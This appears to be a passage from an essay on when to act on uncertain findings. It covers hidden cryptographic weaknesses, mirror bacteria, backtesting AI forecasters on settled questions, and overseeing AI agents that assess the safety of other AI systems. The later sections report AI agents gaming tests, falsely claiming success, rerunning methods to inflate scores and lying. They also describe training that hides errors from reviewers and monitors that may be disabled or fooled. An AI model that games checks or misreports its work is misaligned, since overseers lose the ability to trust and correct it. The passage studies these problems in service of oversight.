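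Organisations have much less information about some other discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated on 5 December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and were keeping their methods secret. They said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that neither NIST nor the companies have named the affected algorithms, and he warns that a rushed upgrade could bring down important systems. An organisation can still follow the advice to migrate, which was already good before the discoveries, but it can't estimate *p* or *C* for its own systems or tell which of them to move first.

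### Mirror bacteria

The cryptographers could study the attack without running it, but biologists have no equally safe way to find out what mirror bacteria would do. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and living things nearly always use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years.

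In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria became one of their leading proposals, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of them had earlier worked towards mirror life themselves, and that they did not believe anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria.

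The warning about mirror life rests on the fact that immune systems and predators recognise other organisms largely by the shapes of their molecules. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) take seriously the possibility that a small initial population of mirror organisms could spread widely and do irreversible damage. They conclude that prevention has to come before anyone makes the first one, because containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds.

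Rudner mentioned a similar case in 1953, wondering how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. They calculated from well-tested physics that such a reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it. Ecologists have no equally good theory for predicting whether a new kind of organism would survive in soil or seawater.

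The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises what speakers said at the Academies' September 2025 workshop on the subject, without presenting it as a consensus. One speaker said that experts disagree about how dangerous self-replicating mirror cells would be in nature, and that significant evidence is missing. Open questions include whether mirror organisms could find enough food, whether predators could eat them, and how quickly an immune system would respond. Another speaker suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism.

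Researchers can study some of this with proxies. Workshop participants suggested testing immune responses to agreed-upon mirror molecules in animals or small lab-grown tissues. A weak response would be a bad sign. A strong response would be only limited reassurance, because mirror molecules do not reproduce, so these tests can't show whether an immune system would keep up with a growing infection.

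Someone might act on a finding that mirror bacteria would be harmless outside the laboratory. If the finding is true, waiting loses little, since the technology is years away and many of the hoped-for medical uses need only mirror molecules. "Confronting risks of mirror life", the 2024 warning, supports continued research on those molecules. If the finding is false, acting on it could do enormous harm. With *L* = 1 and *C* = 1,000,000, the threshold is 99.9999%, and nobody could be that confident from current knowledge of ecology and immunology.

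A critic can object that such arithmetic would stop any research, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe and give it a huge *C*. This is a good reason to demand a specific mechanism and to ask what people would give up by not going ahead. The case against making mirror bacteria describes a fairly specific mechanism, and people would give up fairly little by not making them. The case is weaker for earlier steps, such as making mirror proteins, where the benefits are larger and the danger is less direct.

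Much of the practical debate about mirror life is therefore about where to stop. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) describes how scientists in the 1970s paused some work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. At the Asilomar meeting in 1975 they agreed to continue under strict guidelines, which let them start with the safest experiments and relax the rules as they learned more. Researchers working towards mirror life can also learn from early steps, but none of those steps would show them how a complete mirror organism behaves in the wild. One workshop speaker asked for unambiguous technical milestones at which work would halt while people reviewed the evidence. Another proposed the mirror ribosome, which would build a mirror cell's proteins, as a possible red line.

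Kalra and colleagues doubt that adjusting the rules as the science advances would work, because they expect few reliable warning signs. They want the United States to commit clearly to not making mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying, and to work with China and other scientific powers on shared restraint. In November 2026, Nield reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that there may be a way to detect mirror organisms. A detector might help inspectors enforce a ban, but it would be much less useful after an escape if nothing could stop the organisms from spreading.

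### Before acting on an AI scientist's finding

Suppose an AI scientist at an AI company studies the company's safety monitors, programs that read the work of other AI systems and flag misbehaviour. It reports that one monitor is redundant and that switching it off would cut the computing bill by a tenth.

The overseer should ask who bears the consequences of each error. The company saves money if the finding is true, but if it is false, the harm falls mostly on customers and on people who have never heard of the company. The company therefore has a reason to underestimate *C*, so the overseer should get that estimate from someone who does not benefit from the savings. She shouldn't take it from the AI scientist either, because a system that has overlooked a danger will leave it out of both its finding and its estimate of the harm.

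She also needs to know what people could reverse. A reversible decision can have consequences that are hard to undo, so it helps to list the consequences separately. For example, staff can switch the monitor back on within minutes, but they can't take back any data that leaked while it was off.

Finally, she should choose an early sign of a mistake, something that would look different if the finding were false. In CAST, the extra deaths became visible only by comparison with a placebo group. Here the sign would be serious misbehaviour that this monitor flags and the others miss. Suppose that happens once in every 10,000 tasks and the company runs 100,000 tasks a day. If the company switches the monitor off for all but a random 5% of tasks, that sample will contain one such case every two days on average. There is about a 5% chance that the sample will contain none for six days, and in that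 time about 57 cases will go unnoticed in the other tasks.

Running the monitor on everything for one more day would be a better test. It should catch about ten such cases and would give up only a day's savings. Before the test, the overseer should write down how many cases would make her keep the monitor, and who has the authority to switch it back on later.

This test works only for fairly common failures. If only one task in ten million has a failure that this monitor catches and the others miss, the company would have to run it for 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a single case. If one such failure could do serious harm, she can't count on an early sign and should set her threshold as if the decision were irreversible.

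## Testing an AI's judgement on questions already answered

An action threshold is useful only if the overseer can trust the probability she compares with it. For slow questions, it would take decades to see how often an AI scientist's 80% predictions come true, so researchers use backtests instead. They give the system a question from the past together with what people knew at the time, and compare its answer with what people have learned since.

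### Scoring a judge against the past

A backtest has four steps:

1. Choose a question and a date when nobody knew the answer, for example whether the continents had moved, as of the end of 1930.
2. Give the judge the evidence available on that date and nothing later.
3. Ask for a probability, because a bare yes or no hides the difference between a guess and a firm belief.
4. Compare the probability with the later answer, and average the scores over many questions.

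The usual score is again the squared difference between forecast and outcome, known as the Brier score. Suppose two judges each consider one theory that turned out true and one that turned out false:

Judge A says 0.80 and 0.30: ((0.80 − 1)² + (0.30 − 0)²) ÷ 2 = 0.065

Judge B says 0.99 and 0.70: ((0.99 − 1)² + (0.70 − 0)²) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.245

Judge B was almost certain of the true theory but did hardly better than someone who always says 0.5 and scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence makes a judge's score worse on average. A judge who believes a theory has a 70% chance of being true can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 0.7, and a worse score of 0.25 by saying 0.9.

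The score also needs a baseline. If one theory in ten turns out true, a judge who knows only that figure and answers 0.1 every time will score 0.09, which looks excellent next to 0.25.

### How the answer leaks in

The main difficulty is keeping later knowledge out. A language model released in 2026 was trained on text about Warren and Marshall's Nobel Prize, so asking it about stomach bacteria as of 1955 mostly tests its memory. Instructing it to ignore later knowledge doesn't help much. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, keeping the same style. A model they had trained to date texts most often placed the results in the twenty-first century. When they asked models to answer questions as if from that period, up to a fifth of the replies contained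 remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note that later knowledge is especially hard to suppress when it affects the answer only indirectly.

A safer method is to ask only about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. But the cutoffs developers state are approximate. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, tested a version of GPT-4o whose answers denied any knowledge of events after October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was in November, it gave the date of that month's meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. The model's release date is a safer limit, because its training data can't include anything written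 later.

An AI that can search the web must be tested with a search engine restricted to old pages, but these restrictions are unreliable. Website owners update pages without changing the dates on them, and search engines rank old pages by what has become important since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic.

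Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses a question written in 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an AI can infer from the test's date that the answer is no. Scientific questions often have this flaw. If a tester in 2026 says that the question "Will physicists find a magnetic monopole by 2050?" has already been answered, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions that the tester could have settled by now, whatever the answer turned out to be. For scientific questions, that usually means adding a deadline that has passed.

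A small leak can improve a score considerably. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as something that pulls the forecast part of the way towards the true answer. If a judge would give a true theory a probability of 0.4 without a leak, its squared error is 0.36. A half-remembered fact that moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.7, cuts the error by three quarters, to 0.09. Under this model, leaks improve scores most on questions whose answers surprised people at the time and that later writers covered heavily. Continental drift and the ulcer bacteria fit both descriptions, so the cases a historian of science would think of first are among the worst for testing a modern model.

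Testers often look for leaks by checking whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison is uninformative. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Models have more information about the world close to their cutoff, and that legitimate knowledge produces the same pattern as a leak.

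To measure the leak, a tester needs a comparison from outside the backtest. The tester can look for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, or use an older model whose own cutoff comes before all the questions. Suppose the tested model's error rises from 0.14 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the older model's error on the same questions rises from 0.22 to 0.24. The later questions were apparently harder by 0.02, so the remaining 0.04 is the estimated leak, and the corrected error for the earlier questions is 0.18. This works only if both models' errors would have risen by the same amount without leaked answers.

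### Forecasting what researchers will do

*Proof of Time* applies these ideas to research. Working offline from its snapshot of the earlier literature, a model makes predictions in four domains, mostly about research on language processing:

| Domain | What the model predicts | What counts as the right answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Which of four new papers will have the most citations, how all four will rank, or roughly how many each will get | Google Scholar in November 2025 | 600 |
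| Awards | Which of four tiers a paper reached, from a secondary collection to best paper | The conferences' decisions | 319 |
| Researchers' directions | Which field a professor will work in, or which unsigned paper is theirs | Their papers from 2025 | 158 |
| Benchmark records | The range in which an AI model's test score will fall | Public rankings in October 2025 | 45 |

Access to the snapshot helped most in predicting researchers' directions, where average accuracy rose from almost zero to about two thirds. Without the snapshot, the models couldn't see the professors' earlier publications, so the improvement is due more to having that information than to judgement. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points on citations and barely changed on awards, the domain closest to judging quality.

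The best of the 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right award tier for 33.6% of the 122 papers from 2025. Random guessing would get 25%, and five models did worse. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0%, which is hard to explain by poor judgement alone. Of 1,759 runs reviewed across the benchmark, 29% used up their message allowance before giving an answer. Low scores therefore partly reflect trouble with searching files and finishing within the message limit.

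Seven of the models also did better on the 2025 award papers than on older ones, whose results they could have memorised. GPT-5.2 scored 3.5% on the older papers and 28.7% on the 2025 ones. The two sets probably differ in difficulty, so the higher scores don't rule out leaks, for the reason Zhang and Stadie give.

The benchmark's creators call it "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check the outcomes, but they are only proxies for an idea's quality. The citation counts cover the year of publication, and the awards reflect a committee's opinion. A high score would therefore show that a model can predict early reception, as the citation-trained judges do.

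Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects that a model can't have read about. A tester would collect a project's notes, code and meeting records, cut them off at some point, and compare how the model continues the work with what the researchers did. The tester could also ask the model which of the planned experiments would succeed. These projects involve the fuzzy judgements AI scientists have to make, and their outcomes are already known. However, teams that abandoned a project after three months are less likely to have kept good records, so a tester should ask a laboratory for everything it started in a given year to avoid leaving those projects out.

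The number of available cases depends on the model's training cutoff. A model whose training data ends in June 2026 can be tested in December only on questions that took less than six months to answer. Bowkis and colleagues propose using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, because more research has been completed since those dates. To test judgement on questions that took decades to answer, researchers need models trained only on old text.

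### Models that have read only old text

Talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters, was the largest such model its developers knew of in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals and patents (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Machina Mirabilis, whose models are also called GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on text from before 1900, then gave it extra training on old physics texts to prepare it for making discoveries.

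Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested Talkie and GPT-1900 on historical events and school science questions in *A Language Model from 1913*. Talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of events before its cutoff, and GPT-1900 did so for 5.6%. On the harder set of science questions, Talkie scored 35.6% and GPT-1900 scored 23.9%, about the same as guessing. A modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 51.6%.

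After seeing a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s that was unfamiliar to it, Talkie wrote some correct one-line programs. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that Talkie understands inverse functions, but they say its programming is still far from notable.

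Later facts still got into Talkie's training text. It could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, list some of his laws, and give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in because libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a document, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old ones. Modern AI tools for transcribing scanned pages can also insert modern facts, so the developers used older software that makes many more spelling errors. They then had a Claude model grade Talkie's replies during training, which influenced how Talkie converses.

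Luo and colleagues trained a model on text meant to end in 1913, and traced two leaks of later text to serial publications. The library had dated some series by their first volume, so volumes from decades later passed the filter, and the model had information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Tests of scientific judgement are especially exposed to this error because scientists publish mostly in journals, which are serials. The standard Machina Mirabilis model's data also includes some text from after 1900, as its developer acknowledges on the page for a more strictly filtered version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

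The measured leaks are small. Even under a lenient standard, Talkie could recall only 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, and GPT-1900 only 0.2%. But Talkie could recall only about a third of the earlier events it was expected to, so it may well have learned later facts that it can't recall either. Zhang and Stadie's example shows that even a partly learned fact can greatly improve a forecast.

A model can also know less about the years just before its official cutoff than about earlier ones. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese texts up to 1840. Its knowledge of events starts to decline well before that year, because historians compiled the court chronicles of one reign only after the next had begun, and the chronicles in its training data stop at 1820. Scientists also need time to discuss new work and put it in textbooks, so Talkie has probably seen much more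 about the geology of 1920 than about that of 1929.

Researchers can also train a series of models with different cutoffs. *SciTBERT* (2026) presents 13 models of scientific and technical text, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, each trained from scratch. They are encoders, which turn text into numbers that another program can use for prediction, so they can't explain a judgement.

| Model | Training text ends | Longest delay testable by the end of 2026 | Main weakness as a judge |
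|---|---|---|---|
| A new leading model | Shortly before its release | Months | Few settled questions |
| Earliest *SciTBERT* model | 2013 | 13 years | Cannot write an argument |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 96 years | Weak at science, some leaks |
| GPT-1900 | About 1900 | About 126 years | Near guessing on school science |

The models that can be tested on questions no quick experiment can settle are much weaker than the AI scientists an overseer would want to assess. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough old text in English exists to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT of 2022, which would be far behind the leading systems of late 2026.

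### Asking Talkie about continental drift

Talkie's training text ends in the middle of the dispute over continental drift, four years after the New York symposium and more than thirty years before the *Eltanin* profile. Nobody seems to have published a test of Talkie on continental drift, although Yakura and colleagues have used the model in a study of how people today see the morals of the past.

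Such a test would be easy to run. A researcher could first check whether Talkie recognises later terms such as "plate tectonics", then give it summaries of the arguments on both sides and ask for a probability. She should repeat the question in many wordings, because a weak model's answer may depend heavily on the phrasing. Talkie was trained mainly on English text, so its information about Wegener would come mostly from the 1924 translation and his British and American critics.

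An answer of 0.9 would not show good judgement by itself, because a credulous model would give 0.9 for any theory. The researcher would also need to ask the same question about rejected theories, including sunken land bridges, the shrinking Earth and Rosenow's theory of infected teeth. A dozen further questions about the Atlantic would add little, because a model that is right about continental drift will get most of them right too, so the whole dispute counts as roughly one case.

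### Why famous vindications are a biased sample

A tester who collects cases from popular histories will find outsiders who turned out to be right, such as Wegener and Marshall, but few of the many who were wrong, because hardly anyone writes about them. Suppose 1,000 outsiders challenge their fields, 10 are right, and historians later write about only those 10. One judge always backs the outsider, giving a probability of 0.95 that the outsider is right. Another always sides with the field and gives a probability of 0.01.

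| Rule | Right on the 10 remembered cases | Brier score | Right on all 1,000 cases | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back the outsider | 10 | 0.0025 | 10 | 0.89 |
| Side with the field | 0 | 0.98 | 990 | 0.0099 |

Always siding with the outsider gives the right answer in every remembered case but the wrong answer in 99% of all cases. A developer who trained an AI scientist on the remembered cases would reward it for accepting outsiders' claims, most of which are false.

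But a judge that always sides with the field gets an almost perfect average score on the 1,000 cases while missing every important discovery. Testers therefore also need to measure how well a judge picks out promising theories that the field rejects. For example, they can ask it which 50 of the 1,000 deserve a cheap experiment. A random choice of 50 would include one of the ten correct theories about half the time at best. A judge whose 50 included five of them would be very valuable, even if it gave none of them a probability above 0.2.

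There are also few known vindications. Radomski and colleagues describe prematurely abandoned or ignored hypotheses as "quite rare" and name only three prominent ones: continental drift, the bacterial cause of ulcers, and Mendel's theory of heredity. Someone guessing by coin toss would get all three right one time in eight. There may also be good hypotheses that nobody has revived, which no backtest can include.

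A fairer sample starts from a list made before the outcomes were known. The 67 papers submitted to the Australian gastroenterology meeting in 1983 would make such a list, if the society kept them, and so would the grant applications from a single year. The tester then has to find out what became of every item, including the dull ones.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a judge is right 70% of the time or only 60%. She accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when the true figure is 60%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a judge who really reaches 70%. The number of cases she needs is

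*n* = (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3))² ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 181

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, split between errors in either direction, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Telling 65% from 60% would take about 740 cases. Comparing two judges on separate sets of questions takes about 360 cases per judge, even for the ten-point difference.

These cases have to be independent. Suppose 180 questions come from 30 disputes, with six questions on each, and the correlation between a judge's results within a dispute is 0.5. The 180 questions are then worth only

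180 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 51

independent ones. Related questions also reward gambling, as Paleka and colleagues point out. A model that commits itself fully to one side of a large dispute will do brilliantly on all the related questions if that side wins. When many models take the test, a lucky gambler may come top ahead of a more careful judge.

### Wrong verdicts and slow questions

The later verdict can also be wrong. A tester in 1955 scoring judgements from 1940 would have used Palmer's study to mark Freedberg and Barron's bacteria as contamination, and would have given points to any judge who had dismissed them.

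Random mistakes in the answer key mostly make judges harder to tell apart. If one answer in ten is wrong, a judge that is right 70% of the time appears to be right 66% of the time, and one at 60% appears to be at 58%. Telling them apart then takes about 290 cases instead of 181. Mistakes that follow the field's beliefs are worse, because a judge that shares those beliefs is marked right when it is wrong, and a larger sample won't correct this. The tester can reduce this risk by including only verdicts that rest on at least two different methods, such as continental drift, which is supported by separate evidence from magnetism and earthquakes. She should also keep the original answers to rescore them if a verdict changes.

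Skill at judging questions that are answered quickly may not carry over to questions that take years to answer. A model can learn to predict which experiments will work within a week without learning to predict which research programmes will succeed after fifteen years, much as the professionals Kahneman and Klein describe were expert at some parts of their jobs and poor at others. Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can directly measure whether a skill transfers to a task that nobody can score.

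Researchers could use past data to test whether skill at short-term forecasts carries over to long-term ones. They could fit a prediction program to the 2013 *SciTBERT* model, using only outcomes known by 2013, and have it forecast which papers from that year other researchers would be using after two years and after twelve. If they built fifty such programs with different methods, they could check whether the best at two years were also the best at twelve. A strong relationship would make two-year scores more useful, at least for programs of this kind and for questions about which papers get used. It would be weaker evidence about how well a leading language model judges whether a theory is true.

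### A test set that an overseer could use

A usable test set might contain 300 disputes, enough to tolerate some errors in the answer key. The tester draws the disputes at random from lists made while they were still open, and uses only one main question from each dispute. If disputes in which an outsider was right are very rare on the lists, she can include all of them and a random tenth of the others, as long as each of the others she includes counts ten times in the average.

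For each dispute, the judge receives documents from the period, without later notes, and gives a probability that the claim is true and a recommendation on whether it deserves a cheap test. The tester can score the recommendation only roughly, because a failed experiment may still have been worth doing. She compares the judge's scores with those it would have earned by always predicting the base rate, or by adopting the view most specialists held on the same date.

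The tester should use disputes that were settled after the model's release. If there are too few, she can add older ones, but she should report those results separately and use an older model to estimate how much leaked answers affected them. She should also group the results by how long each question took to settle, and keep the questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

If an AI scientist clearly beats both baselines on disputes that took up to two years to settle, the overseer could let it decide which similar claims get a cheap test, such as staining ten old slides. She could also use its probabilities in her threshold calculations for similar claims if, in the settled disputes, about 30% of the claims it rated at 30% turned out true.

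The same score would not justify letting it approve a drug. Perhaps 30 of its 300 answers would have a stated confidence of 98% or higher. Even if all 30 were correct, its true error rate at that confidence level could be almost 10%, because a system that is wrong that often still gets 30 in a row right about one time in twenty. Success on two-year questions also would not justify letting it close a line of research that might need fifteen years to succeed. When the developer replaces the model, the new version needs a test with newer questions, since its training data may include the answers to the old ones.

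## Supervising judgements whose answer has not arrived

A backtest measures how well an AI scientist judged questions that people have since settled. It doesn't show whether the system's verdict on a new question is right, but an overseer still has to decide what to do with that verdict. The stakes are highest when AI systems judge the safety of other AI systems. Developers hope that AI agents will do much of the research needed to make future AI safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could leave everyone confident in a dangerous system, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

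### How honest research could reach a wrong verdict

They picture a chain of AI agents. Each generation works with human researchers to study the next one and to estimate the probability that it is covertly pursuing goals of its own. If that probability is low enough, the developer releases the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. The argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can safely observe how a powerful agent would behave when it could do serious harm, so researchers infer this from proxies and combine many such inferences. Human judgement is systematically unreliable at both tasks.
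2. Developers train agents partly on human approval. Where reviewers are wrong in a consistent way, this training rewards work that contains the errors they miss.
3. The final safety assessment therefore contains errors that have already survived review.
4. In most sciences later experiments would expose such errors. Here the first clear evidence may be the harm that a released system does.
5. Agents therefore have to do these tasks well before the release, and nobody has a reliable way to train them to.

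The second step can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers catch 90. Training that penalises the caught errors might reduce those 90 to 9 and leave the other 10 unchanged. The total falls from 100 to 19, but the share that reviewers miss rises from a tenth to more than half. An overseer who counts only the caught errors will think the agent has become ten times more reliable.

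Human researchers also want to please their reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI errors would be harder to spot. Training pushes an agent to please reviewers more strongly than a career pushes a person. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would let the model being tested work out the test's purpose. Reviewers may have to hurry because agents write so much, and some future arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes because they share their training.

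The direct evidence for this is still thin. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Agents can therefore produce work that only looks finished, but these figures include only the cases that people caught. Nobody can count undetected errors directly, so Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team hide errors in a body of research while another team searches for them with AI help.

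### The aether and other shared mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science to support their view of human judgement. They write that whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or spent huge effort on unproductive ones. Their main example is the aether, which they describe as widely accepted despite a lack of evidence.

Nineteenth-century physicists had evidence for the aether, the substance they thought carried light, but they interpreted all of it by assuming that a wave needs a medium. Early in the century, experiments had shown that light behaves like a wave, and every other wave physicists knew of travelled through something, such as water or air. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel calculated how far moving matter should drag the aether along with it, and Hippolyte Fizeau's 1851 measurements of light in flowing water agreed with Fresnel's formula. The aether is therefore better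 described as a case of many results sharing one false assumption, the problem that worries Bowkis and colleagues most.

The cases of continental drift and ulcers show that a whole field can share an error for decades, and the argument needs little more than that. They don't show how often this happens, because famous mistakes are a selected sample, like famous vindications. Geologists still had fair reasons to doubt Wegener, though not to be certain he was wrong, and most gastroenterologists of the 1980s were right to wait for trials.

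Time matters more than frequency for the fourth step. Geologists could wait for ships to survey the sea floor because nobody was about to do anything dangerous based on their opinion, but a developer planning a release can wait only weeks or months.

Iteration has nonetheless corrected some mistaken releases of AI systems. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed its test cases and that OpenAI's o3 often lied. He reports that within months, later models behaved much better in automated audits. Developers could fix these faults because people could read what the models were doing and the models were too weak to do irreversible damage. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the first release for which neither condition holds. Iteration will help more than they expect if the faults of such a system would show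 up earlier in weaker ones, but nobody knows whether that would happen.

### Ten studies with one shared assumption

A safety assessment usually rests on several studies, and how much they should reassure us depends on what they have in common. In a hypothetical example, ten studies test whether an AI system is safe. A safe system passes each study with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.45. The overseer initially considers the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

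Each pass doubles the odds that the system is safe, because 0.9 ÷ 0.45 = 2. If the studies are independent, ten passes give odds of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, and the probability that the system is unsafe is

1 ÷ 1,025 ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose all ten studies assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. There is a 10% chance that this assumption fails, and then an unsafe system also passes each study with probability 0.9. Compared with a safe system, an unsafe one is now

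0.9 × (1 ÷ 1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

times as likely to pass all ten studies. The probability that it is unsafe is 0.101 ÷ 1.101, or about 9%. An overseer whose action threshold is 98% would release the system on the first calculation and hold it back on the second, with the same ten results in front of her.

| Studies passed | Probability unsafe, independent studies | Probability unsafe, shared assumption |
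|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

One study of the assumption itself would help a great deal, while ten more studies of the same kind would hardly help. Suppose the new study would expose a false assumption 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing wrong, the probability that the system is unsafe falls from 9.2% to about 2.2%. The overseer could also have based five of the original ten studies on one assumption and five on an unrelated one. If each assumption had a 10% chance of failing, ten passes would have left a 1.6% probability that the system is unsafe.

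To do any of this, she has to know what the studies share. A shared technique is easy to spot, but other connections are not. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them do. For example, if someone tosses two coins and turns a third to show heads when they match and tails when they don't, any two of the coins look unrelated, but together they determine the third. Comparing studies in pairs would miss a connection like that.

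Reading fewer papers makes the problem smaller, but if an agent chooses which papers matter, the overseer has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new reports instead. A second agent would read only those reports and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the accuracy of its predictions would determine the first agent's score. This would save people a lot of reading. But if the original papers share a mistake, the highest-scoring reports will repeat it, because that helps the second agent predict the papers' conclusions.

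AI reviewers often fail together too. *SLMJury* (2026) compares small language models as judges of whether answers are correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten three-judge juries 89.61%. If three judges were each right 89% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives a starker example. A model called Jev confidently disagreed with the test's label in 83 cases. The median verdict of three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, matched Jev's answer in 82 of them. Some of the labels may be wrong, and in those cases the models were right. An overseer with no labels can't tell whether the models agree because they are all right or because they have all made the same mistake.

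### Training on work that people can check

If people can't score the task they care about, they can train an agent on a similar task that they can score and hope the skill carries over. For instance, an overseer who wants an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest can train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those results arrive quickly. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. The overseer also can't measure how much of the skill carried over, because that would require scoring the agent on the original task.

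When a score is available, AI researchers can already do impressive work. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten faults in small open models, including flattery, deception and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and trying them out, with about 30 minutes on one chip for each attempt. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

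share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The evaluator combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, while one that closed 30% on all three scored 30%.

The agents reduced all ten faults. Their leading methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly still worked when another AI invented new scenarios to provoke the fault. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers had contributed 30 ideas, and the best agent method beat the best human idea each time. Chen and colleagues don't present this as a fair contest. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly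 150 scored methods.

A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods with confirmed cheating were reported.

In the study, methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise, while methods developed against several did. An overseer who has to train on proxies should therefore use a varied set. But Chen and colleagues could measure transfer only because every test produced a score, and they warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research where no score exists.

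Even in this project, people had to judge whether a more honest model was worth a possible loss in its ability to follow instructions, because no benchmark could settle that. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten projects, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but with their sample sizes the check could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

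The agents also tended to approach problems in similar ways. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique. This did little harm here because the score was informative, but a misleading score would have led them all wrong in the same direction.

There has been much less progress on tasks without a good score. Leike writes that Anthropic's research on scalable oversight (methods for supervising work that people could not judge unaided) focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and didn't get far. His best guess is that extra reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks people have labels for, so those tasks were poor tests of methods that work by improving reasoning.

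### Splitting a judgement into parts

A question that is too hard to judge as a whole may contain parts that people can check. An overseer in 1954 who could not say whether bacteria cause ulcers could still have split Palmer's conclusion into smaller questions, such as whether he examined enough people, whether his samples came from the right part of the stomach, and whether his stain would have shown the bacteria if they were there. The last question was easy to answer, and the answer would have invalidated the whole study.

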